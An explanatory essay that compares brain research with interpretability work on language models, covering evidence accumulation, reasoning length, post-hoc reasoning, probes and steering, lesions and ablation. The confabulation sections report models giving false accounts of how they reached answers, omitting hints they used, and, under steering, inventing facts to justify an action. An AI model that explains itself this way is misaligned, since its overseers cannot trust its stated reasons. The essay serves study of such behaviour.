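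Eight models were tested with both low and high amounts of reasoning. More reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Writing too little during sampling doesn't explain the smaller gain, since gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 for final decisions.

To describe how players use earlier evidence, the researchers fitted a model of behaviour with a memory parameter, β. When β is positive, the weight of a piece of evidence shrinks with its age:

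weight = exp(−β × age in rounds)

With a β of 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts for 37% as much as new evidence. When β is negative, the earliest evidence counts most, so the player is slow to change their mind. When β is zero, all evidence counts equally. The most successful players, human and artificial, had values close to zero, and extended reasoning usually moved the models' values closer to zero. These results agree with the flatter kernels in the letter task.

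But β can describe only weights that steadily rise or steadily fall, so it would not fit a kernel that is high at both ends, like those of the direct answers in the letter task. Guiomar and colleagues warn that β is also hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random. A different parameter, for how firmly the final choice follows the remembered evidence, accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss among the models. So some of the weaker models may have kept a reasonable total of the evidence but failed to choose accordingly.

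The task shows that large models can also have trouble with direct answers. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% probability of being the right one, given what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%.

### A decision variable inside a model?

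Guiomar and colleagues then recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations during 50 games at each level of reasoning and trained probes on them to predict which button it would choose. Probes trained at either level predicted its choices well at that level but failed almost completely at the other, so the model didn't represent its choices in one fixed format.

In one game that the researchers followed closely, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. With high reasoning, the model's activations moved away from the pattern typical of C in round 12 and stayed near the pattern for A from round 14, while with low reasoning they stayed near C to the end. In both cases, the memory that the researchers had inferred from the model's behaviour followed much the same course as the activations.

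This is the closest either study comes to a neuroscientist's recording of a decision variable, but it is one game, and the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the choice would change. They took their readings from the last five tokens of the reasoning in each round, when the text may already have named the button. The probes could therefore be detecting a conclusion the model had written down, rather than a running total of the evidence. The recordings from LIP have a similar weakness, because they may partly reflect the coming eye movement.

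### Reasoning tokens and reaction times

The best-known evidence for a likeness between people and language models comes from comparing how long people take to solve problems with how many tokens models use in their chains of thought. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same was true of whole types of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles about coloured grids took the most of both. An earlier version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had reported this pattern for four types.

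*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the number of tokens the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used on problems and the time people took. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. Across types it was 0.97, but this is based on only seven types.

Problem length alone might produce such a match, since longer problems take people more time to read and give a model more to work through. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that require choosing the best explanation for something. Problem length correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. When the researchers controlled for length, token counts still predicted human times, most clearly in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b. Length therefore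 explains much of the match, but probably not all of it.

Hu and Wang's results for arithmetic support the same point in more detail. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, for instance two numbers against three, or sums with and without carrying. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The larger of the two models showed a similar difference, which a general tendency to be wordy would not produce.

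Even so, it doesn't follow that the models and people were doing the same thing. Carrying is an extra step in the usual method of addition, and an extra step adds work for whoever performs it. Hu and Wang report an objection by Dujmović, who compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. In his replies, de Varda defends the match as a fact about what the two systems achieve, not how they achieve it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), on decisions about which online content to remove, limits its claim in the same way. With that limit, the match in timing can't support the strong version, which is about how the decision gets made.

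The match also varies between tasks and models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models' token counts with human response times for 50 items made of invented words. Token counts rose with response times in OpenAI's o4-mini, but the results did not support a general correspondence across reasoning models. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case where DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the sum.

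Training seems to matter a good deal. Hu and Wang cite an experiment with models that had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, which had learned through rewards for correct answers. The imitators still produced long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. So the match isn't a general property of transformers, even those that write out their reasoning.

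Hu and Wang varied the reasoning setting between low, medium and high, and found that the match with human times hardly changed. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. But the setting barely changed the number of tokens on arithmetic and had modest effects elsewhere, so the match had little opportunity to change. In the four-button task, gpt-oss-20b weighed its evidence very differently at low and high reasoning. Their conclusion may therefore hold only for problems that need little reasoning.

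A model can also predict human timing well and still be bad at weighing evidence. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that Centaur's uncertainty about its answers predicted nearly four million human response times better than an ordinary language model or established cognitive models did. But Centaur did little better than chance in the four-button task.

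### How far the strong version holds

The strong version has little support when models answer directly. The seven models in the letter task didn't behave as if they kept a reliable running total, and GPT-5 made poor use of evidence in the four-button task without extended reasoning. Nobody probed for a running total in the letter task, so the models may have one but not use it. Xue and colleagues presented the letters in separate turns of a conversation, and the kernel might look different if all the letters came in a single prompt.

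When they reason in writing, the better models give early and late evidence nearly equal weight, as people and rats do. The models seem to do so by going back over the evidence and writing down the result. A rat can't replay the clicks, so it has to add them up as they come. The flat kernels therefore show only that the outcomes are similar, and a researcher who used them to predict a model's other errors could go wrong. The rats' errors came mainly from noise in handling each click, while a model that recounts a list is more likely to skip a letter or lose its place. In the four-button task, too, people and models with similar success rates had different weaknesses.

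The integration kernel was useful even though the mechanisms in brains and language models probably differ. It showed that models underweight the middle of a sequence when they answer directly, which matters to anyone who gives a model a long series of observations and asks for an immediate answer. Establishing more would require interventions. Xue and colleagues suggest giving a model correct intermediate counts, or altering the counts it has written, and seeing whether the answer and the kernel change. They also propose probing the activations after every letter, which would show whether a model that answers directly had kept count.

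## When is a decision made, and can the decider explain it?

In the letter task, the counts that models wrote down seemed to help produce their answers. In other tasks, a model might reach an answer first and then write reasoning that supports it. People suspect one another of doing the same. A sincere but false account of one's own memory or reasons is called a confabulation, and some neurological patients confabulate so fluently that a listener who didn't know the facts would believe them.

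### Patients and volunteers

The best-known examples come from split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. When someone stares at a fixed point, each hemisphere receives only the opposite side of the scene, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw to the right of the point and a snowy scene to the left. He then picked a related picture with each hand, a chicken with the right and a shovel with the left, which the right hemisphere controls. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had received the claw but not the snow, and his explanation for the shovel drew only on the claw.

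In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could say, or show with either hand, whether an object had appeared anywhere in view, though they couldn't compare objects across the midline. Some information may cross by deeper routes, or one hemisphere may pick up hints from movements that the other starts. P.S.'s explanation was still wrong, but researchers have to check in each patient whether the speaking hemisphere has no information about what the other has seen, rather than assume it.

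People with anosognosia are unaware of their own deficit, so someone with a paralysed left arm may insist that it works. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) tested eight people with a paralysed left arm, four of whom denied the paralysis. They placed a rubber hand where the patient's own hand would be, then asked the patient to move it, said that an experimenter would move it, or told the patient to expect no movement. The patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it themselves. Their reports seem to have depended more on what they intended than on what they saw, though four patients is a small group.

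Healthy people also give false reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, volunteers choose between two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps the chosen one for the other before asking them to explain their choice. Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, and volunteers noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu repeated the experiment with 50 online workers who chose the better of two chatbot replies. On four trials each, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice. The workers noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

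Some of the justifications described the reply that the participant had originally chosen, so missing a swap didn't always mean forgetting the choice. Many may also have had no strong preference, since participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same replies only 56.1% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance.

### Models that explain themselves

Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. But the models still had their earlier answer and reasons in the conversation, while the human volunteers couldn't look back. When the earlier answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models' rates changed less, and six models still caught nearly every false statement.

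A model can also describe a choice that it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model is told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. A language model's output is random only when the program picks a token, so every run that reached this point had the same transcript and internal state. The model therefore held no particular choice, and when the researchers asked for it, the answers across runs were spread over all ten options. Once the model had named an option, its explanations supported that option. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the model gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so it could use a hidden choice if there was one. This differs from the case of P.S., whose brain probably did contain the real reason for the shovel.

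In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described another kind of mismatch in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model and may have missed something. But the training text is full of explanations of carrying, so the model could produce one without using that method.

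Models' explanations also leave out influences that matter. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25–39% of the time. None of this shows when the models reached their answers, since an explanation can be false whether the decision came early or late.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

To find out when a model decides, researchers have used probes to predict its answer from its activations just before it starts to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions that ended with "Let's think step by step:" and probed their activations at the colon. On the scale used above for neurons in LIP, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored over 0.9 on most tasks. They scored lowest on logical deduction,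 at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where reasoning helped the models most. It raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and a list of software tools. For each request, the models had to decide whether to use a tool. Probes predicted the decision before the models wrote their first token of reasoning, with a score above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests.

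The researchers then steered the models. To find the direction, they averaged the activations that came before a tool call and subtracted the average of those that came before a decision not to use one. Adding this difference to a model's activations pushes it towards using a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away. At the strongest settings, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned in writing, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the push. The paper's abstract gives the range as 7–79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

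The reasoning usually supported the decision that steering pushed the model towards. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such cases, and on one set of requests they agreed about 58 of the decisions that had flipped towards using a tool. They judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the new action in 53 of these, and had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it in the other 5. Cox and colleagues saw similar inventions under steering, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

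These results show that a push on the activations can change a decision and that the written reasoning may then hide the cause, much as P.S.'s explanation did. They are weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning. Both teams kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, and Cox and colleagues began only after the prompt had ended, so the push could have changed the decision during the reasoning. The probe evidence is also limited, because if a request plainly matches one of the tools, any activation that reflects the match will help predict a tool call, whether or not the model has decided to make one.

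### Stopping the reasoning early

Another method is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer at once. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after each sentence of reasoning. They report that Qwen3-4B's provisional answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over all their tasks. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

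The average conceals large differences between tasks. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results before the researchers filtered out brief changes of answer:

| Task | Cases in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 19.4% |

So the model's first answer changed in four out of five numerical problems. Even when the answer stays the same, that does not prove the reasoning had no role. A student might guess 12, work through the sum and get 12 again, but the working could have led to a different answer.

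Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar dependence on difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could read the final answer long before another language model could infer it from the reasoning so far. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, and at less similar rates for GPT-OSS 120B. The models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so such remarks seem to reflect real uncertainty.

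When a model does settle on an answer, it may do so abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe a jump, often within a single step, from passing guesses to a stable and confident answer. Later steps don't change that answer's probability. But the jump happens partway through the reasoning, so the earlier steps may well have contributed. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that eventually got the right answer could give it after the first step less than 5% of the time.

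### Decisions that form during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) provide a clearer case of a late decision. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a conversation between several people and had it decide whether to speak. They also trained a classifier on the conversation's words alone, to check how much a probe of the model's activations could learn without any decision by the model. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and the classifier 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. In a version of the model trained to answer directly, a probe scored 0.997 before any text appeared, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

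As in the four-button task, the late probe may only be detecting a conclusion already written down, so Mendi and Bent also changed the text. Cutting the reasoning short altered many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length altered even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format, since this model speaks up almost every time it can't reason. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones compared with the filler, so the content also had a modest effect.

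A probe in the middle of the reasoning can mislead in another way. Just before a model writes "Anna", its activations must contain what it needs to write "Anna", even if it is about to reject her as the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They took readings just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet named the right one, and trained separate probes for the next candidate it would mention and for its final answer:

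| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The next candidate mentioned | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

This pattern doesn't always hold. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, probes predicted its final answer much better than the next option it would mention, even before it had written any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it wasn't just detecting the correct option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result.

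Han and colleagues also swapped activations during the puzzles. When they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's, the next name changed to the other candidate's in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This suggests that the activations controlled the next word but had little effect on the final answer. However, the researchers call the experiment exploratory, and their separate attempt at steering failed its own check, so they draw no firm conclusion about causes.

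### The readiness potential

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar early signal. In Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment, people watched a fast clock, flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, and reported when they had first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow change called the readiness potential. According to *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported intention. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision.

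Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2012, based on evidence accumulation. There is no evidence to add up when someone moves at will, so their model adds up random fluctuations in brain activity. Leaving out the scaling for the length of a time step, the signal x changes at each step by

Δx = I − kx + noise

Here I is a constant push that represents the instruction to move at some point, and kx is a leak that grows with the signal x. Without noise, x would level off at I/k, where the push and the leak cancel out. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, that level is 0.2. If a movement requires x to reach 0.3, the person moves only when noise carries it there.

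The slow build-up comes partly from the way researchers average their recordings. They line up many trials at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Every trial ends with x at the threshold, so the average climbs towards that point, even though no event in any single trial marks the start of the climb. Similarly, if we lined up all the days on which a share reached a record high and averaged its price over the weeks before them, the price would appear to climb steadily towards the record, but nobody would have decided on the record weeks in advance. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) adds that real brain noise drifts slowly instead of varying independently from moment to moment, and explores how the model behaves with such noise. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary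 Movement* explains that, on Schurger's account, the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report it.

The 2012 team tested the idea by interrupting people with unpredictable sounds and having them press a button in response. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the fastest responses followed a slow drift that had begun well before the sound. People couldn't have decided to respond to a sound they didn't know was coming, so the drift must have begun before any such decision. It left some people closer to the threshold when the sound came.

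The question is still open. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that the evidence for random fluctuations is indirect, and that a model with no randomness during the build-up can explain the data about as well. In Schurger's own model, the constant push contributes more than the noise. When Bogler and colleagues simulated it 10,000 times, 52.7% of the movements came in the first five seconds, while the push was still raising the signal, so many movements did not come from a signal hovering near the threshold and crossing it by chance. *Probing for intentions* says the meaning of the readiness potential is still contested. *The performance of mind* objects to Libet's conclusion because his participants had consciously agreed to move before the experiment began and left only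 the exact moment open.

The averaging effect can't explain the probes' success with language models, because Libet averaged only trials that ended in a movement, whereas the probes had to tell two outcomes apart in cases they hadn't been trained on. Still, both a brain and a language model can lean towards an outcome, strongly enough for an observer to predict it, before committing to it.

### Telling a decision from a leaning

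To separate the two, researchers would need to change the early state and the later events independently. In a language model, they could shift the activations along the direction that a probe reads, at every token of the prompt, stopping before the reasoning begins. The shift should be no larger than the normal difference between prompts that lead to opposite answers, and a shift of the same size in an unrelated direction would serve as a control. The model would then either write new reasoning or be given the reasoning it wrote in an earlier run without the shift.

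If the early state holds a decision, the answer should change in both conditions, even when the old reasoning contradicts the new answer. If it holds only a leaning, the shift may change the answer by influencing new reasoning, but restoring the old reasoning should bring back the original answer. If the answer changes in neither condition, the probe was probably reading something the model doesn't use, or the shift was too small.

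Cox and colleagues did part of this by leaving the early state alone and changing the reasoning. In one task, models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history, and probes could predict their answers almost perfectly in advance, with scores of at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in at most 20% of cases. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. They regard the answer as formed before the reasoning, and treat whether something can override it later as a separate question. But because one bad argument changed the answer so often, the early answer looks more like a leaning than a decision.

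## What can damage reveal about how a system works?

Researchers can change a language model's internal state and run the same prompt again. Neurologists can seldom do anything like that to a person, so much of what they know comes from damage caused by strokes, tumours and injuries. In 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon in Paris, described a patient who could say almost nothing but "tan", though he seemed to understand a good deal. After the man died, Broca found a lesion in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. He linked their condition to damage further back, in what is now called Wernicke's area.

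Both men inferred that the lost ability depended on the damaged tissue. But an ability can depend on tissue that has a much more general function. For example, someone who loses their sight can't read a printed page, but people use their eyes for everything they see, including print.

### One dissociation or two

Neuropsychologists compare a patient's performance on different tasks to show that damage has a specific effect. A patient who fails one task but manages another shows a single dissociation. The brain might have a separate part for the failed task, or that task might just be harder.

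People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, usually read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice". Suppose that all reading draws on one pool of 100 units, and that a concrete word needs 40 working units and an abstract word needs 70. If damage leaves only 50 units working, the person can still read concrete words but not abstract ones, even though both use the same pool.

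A double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern, rules this explanation out, because no amount of damage to the pool could impair the concrete words and spare the abstract ones. In 1981 Elizabeth Warrington reported such a patient, known as CAV, who read abstract words better than concrete ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, point out that CAV was the only one on record, which is odd if the brain has a separate part for each kind of word.

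Many neuropsychologists treated a double dissociation as strong evidence for modules, components that each do one job largely on their own. This inference already assumes that the mind has parts with distinct functions. It also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before and that different people's brains have a similar layout, since the two halves of the evidence come from two people.

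Damage is easier to study in an artificial network in some ways. Copies of a model are identical, so a researcher can try a thousand different ablations on the same model, though two models trained separately may have different layouts. The parameters also don't reorganise themselves after an ablation. But the researcher is usually still trying to find out whether the parts have distinct functions.

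### Many patients

Lesion-symptom mapping studies a large group of patients instead of two striking cases. Researchers outline each patient's lesion on a brain scan, align the scans to a standard brain, and divide that brain into small cubes called voxels. At each voxel they compare the patients who have damage there with those who don't. Suppose that 30 of 100 stroke patients have damage at a certain voxel and correctly name 40% of the pictures in a test, while the other 70 patients name 75%. If a difference that large would rarely arise by chance, the researchers mark the voxel on a map of places where damage is linked to trouble naming things.

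A map may have 100,000 voxels. If the researchers accepted any difference that chance produces only 5% of the time, they would expect to mark about 5,000 voxels as important for naming even if none were. They therefore need a much stricter threshold.

Strokes follow blood vessels, so a blocked artery tends to damage the same neighbouring regions together, and studying more patients won't solve this problem. If 28 of the 30 patients with damage to region B also have damage to region A, and A matters for naming, then B will look important for naming even if it isn't. Large lesions also tend to impair many abilities at once, so researchers often adjust for lesion size. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate one component and leave its neighbours intact.

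### A small network that misreads

Deep dyslexia was hard to explain with modules. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "night" as "sleep", and visual errors, such as reading "badge" as "bandage". They also make mixed errors, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". If one module recognises letters and another handles meaning, then two kinds of error suggest two lesions. But almost every patient who makes errors of meaning when reading also makes visual ones, and it is unclear why the two lesions nearly always occur together.

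In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) used a simulation to study the effects of damage. They trained a small recurrent network to turn the letters of 40 words into meanings, represented by 68 semantic features. The units for meaning influenced one another, so their activations changed over several steps before settling. Training gave each word an attractor, a stable pattern that similar patterns settle into, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same lake.

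Damage moves the boundaries between the valleys, so the activations for "cat" may settle on a nearby meaning, such as "dog". Damage to the semantic side of the network, far from the units for letters, can also cause visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) explains these errors by the network's tendency to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. "Cat" and "cot" start close together, and the attractors have to pull them apart, which they may fail to do after damage.

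The damaged networks made many mixed errors, as patients do, and a single lesion was enough to produce the whole pattern of errors. But Hinton and Shallice found that damage almost anywhere in the network produced this pattern. The errors therefore revealed something about how the network worked but very little about where the damage was, which a neurologist would most like to know.

### A double dissociation without modules

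In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined a later version of the network that pronounced words through their meaning. Its designers had given concrete words more semantic features than abstract ones. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, because concrete words had more features to support one another, the network made better use of its recurrent connections when reading them, and relied more on the forward connections from the letters when reading abstract words. Damage to the forward connections therefore impaired its reading of abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired its reading of concrete words more.

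The network used both sets of connections for every word, so it didn't have the separate modules for concrete and abstract words that a double dissociation is usually taken to show. The double dissociation did show that the two kinds of word depended on those connections to different degrees, but not what the connections were for.

Plaut also compared lesions of equal size and found that their effects varied enough to cast doubt on studies of single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* used a network with only one mechanism, and argues that its apparent double dissociations were the extremes of a normal distribution. Suppose that 1,000 equal lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will then leave the first task's score more than 20 points above the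 second's, and about 23 will do the reverse. If a journal published one case from each group, the pair would look like evidence for two modules.

Defenders of the method replied that a double dissociation was meant as ordinary evidence rather than proof, and that separate modules may still be the best explanation of a particular pair of patients. Some modellers added that a network in which every unit takes part in everything doesn't produce genuine double dissociations, and that Plaut's network was different because it had two sets of connections with somewhat different functions. Chater is more critical, but his position is closer to the defenders' than the titles of their papers suggest. He says that, as an abstract principle, double dissociation can't reliably uncover the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

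### Redundant heads and critical neurons

Networks can often lose parts with little effect. Plaut and Shallice describe a 1986 network that mapped 20 three-letter words to meanings through 20 intermediate units. When its designers removed one of those units at a time, only 1.4% of the answers were wrong. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that transformers could often lose several attention heads without a statistically significant drop in performance, and that some layers needed only one head. Larger networks seem to tolerate damage better. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, ablating a component in a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable language symptoms, but ablating several layers at once did.

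Other ablations are devastating. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would ruin a model. They added noise to the input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero one after another. In 21 models, between 3 and 45 neurons were enough. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. Four neurons were critical in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta:

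| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | about 1,600,000 |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. With all four neurons removed, the model's perplexity was even higher because it assigned high probability to wrong tokens.

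Disabling three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, raised its perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. The paper's abstract links a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but the results show that rise for Gemma-7B.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) asks how a model can be so redundant and yet so vulnerable. The two are compatible, just as an office building with ten lifts can still function when one breaks, but none of them runs if the power fails. The critical neurons appear to be more like the power supply. Qin and colleagues found the same ones whatever the topic or language of the input, provided it was longer than about ten tokens, and in three large models their loss reduced scores on seven different tests to zero. These broad effects are a reason not to call them language neurons, or neurons for grammar or facts. Most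 of them were in the part of the feed-forward stage that adds its result to the residual stream, which all later parts of the model use.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead when other parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the leading token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's own contribution. Without compensation, it should have fallen by at least that much, because the ablation also disturbs later layers that use the layer's output.

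When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. The effects appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing such repair.

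In a well-known test, GPT-2 small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying her name. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 points, and that ablating all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 points because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. When the researchers ablated those as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head individually.

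The eight heads could seem to take over when the first three fail even if they are doing just what they always do. Suppose an early layer adds 10 points to a token's score and a later layer always subtracts 40% of whatever the early layer adds, for a net gain of 6. Without the early layer, the score falls by only those 6 points. The later layer seems to have made up the other 4, although it is still applying the same 40% rule.

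In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such counterweights account for self-repair. They moved a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, rather than only switching the neuron off. At each step they measured how strongly later components supported the correct verdict. Support from a backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise, whereas support from a counterweight should change in proportion to how far the activation has moved. In four models, 68 of the 81 components they tested followed roughly a straight line, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the circuit that handles Mary and John were also counterweights.

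This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but not that they explain every case. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and tested them on one true-or-false task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that when ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair came from components outside the group already known to suppress the leading token. Some of those components may be unidentified counterweights. The paper also found compensation when a model's weights were crudely rounded and nothing was removed, so it isn't limited to ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many individual heads, but it wasn't perfect across all inputs for any of them.

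After a stroke, swelling goes down over days or weeks, and over months connections change and other areas may take on some of the work. A damaged language model compensates within a single run, while its remaining parameters stay unchanged, so retraining is a closer counterpart to a patient's recovery. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph used a network that read single words to study surface dyslexia, in which people have most trouble with words that are both rare and irregularly spelt, such as "yacht". Just after they damaged the network, it had only slightly more trouble with such words than with others. Retraining turned that small difference into a strong dissociation. A patient tested a year after a stroke may likewise show a dissociation caused as much by relearning as by the lesion.

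### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose a task needs either part A or part B, and a third part, C, has nothing to do with it. Ablating any one of the three leaves performance at 100%, so all three look irrelevant. Ablating A and B together reduces performance to zero. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measurements of single parts in an intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

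The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, handles this case better. Start with every part switched off, switch them on one at a time in a random order, and credit each part with the improvement that follows:

Shapley value of a part = average, over all orders, of (performance with the part and those before it − performance with only those before it)

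Whichever of A and B comes on first raises performance from 0 to 100% and is credited with the whole gain. Each comes on before the other in half of the orders, so A and B each have a value of one half, and C has a value of zero.

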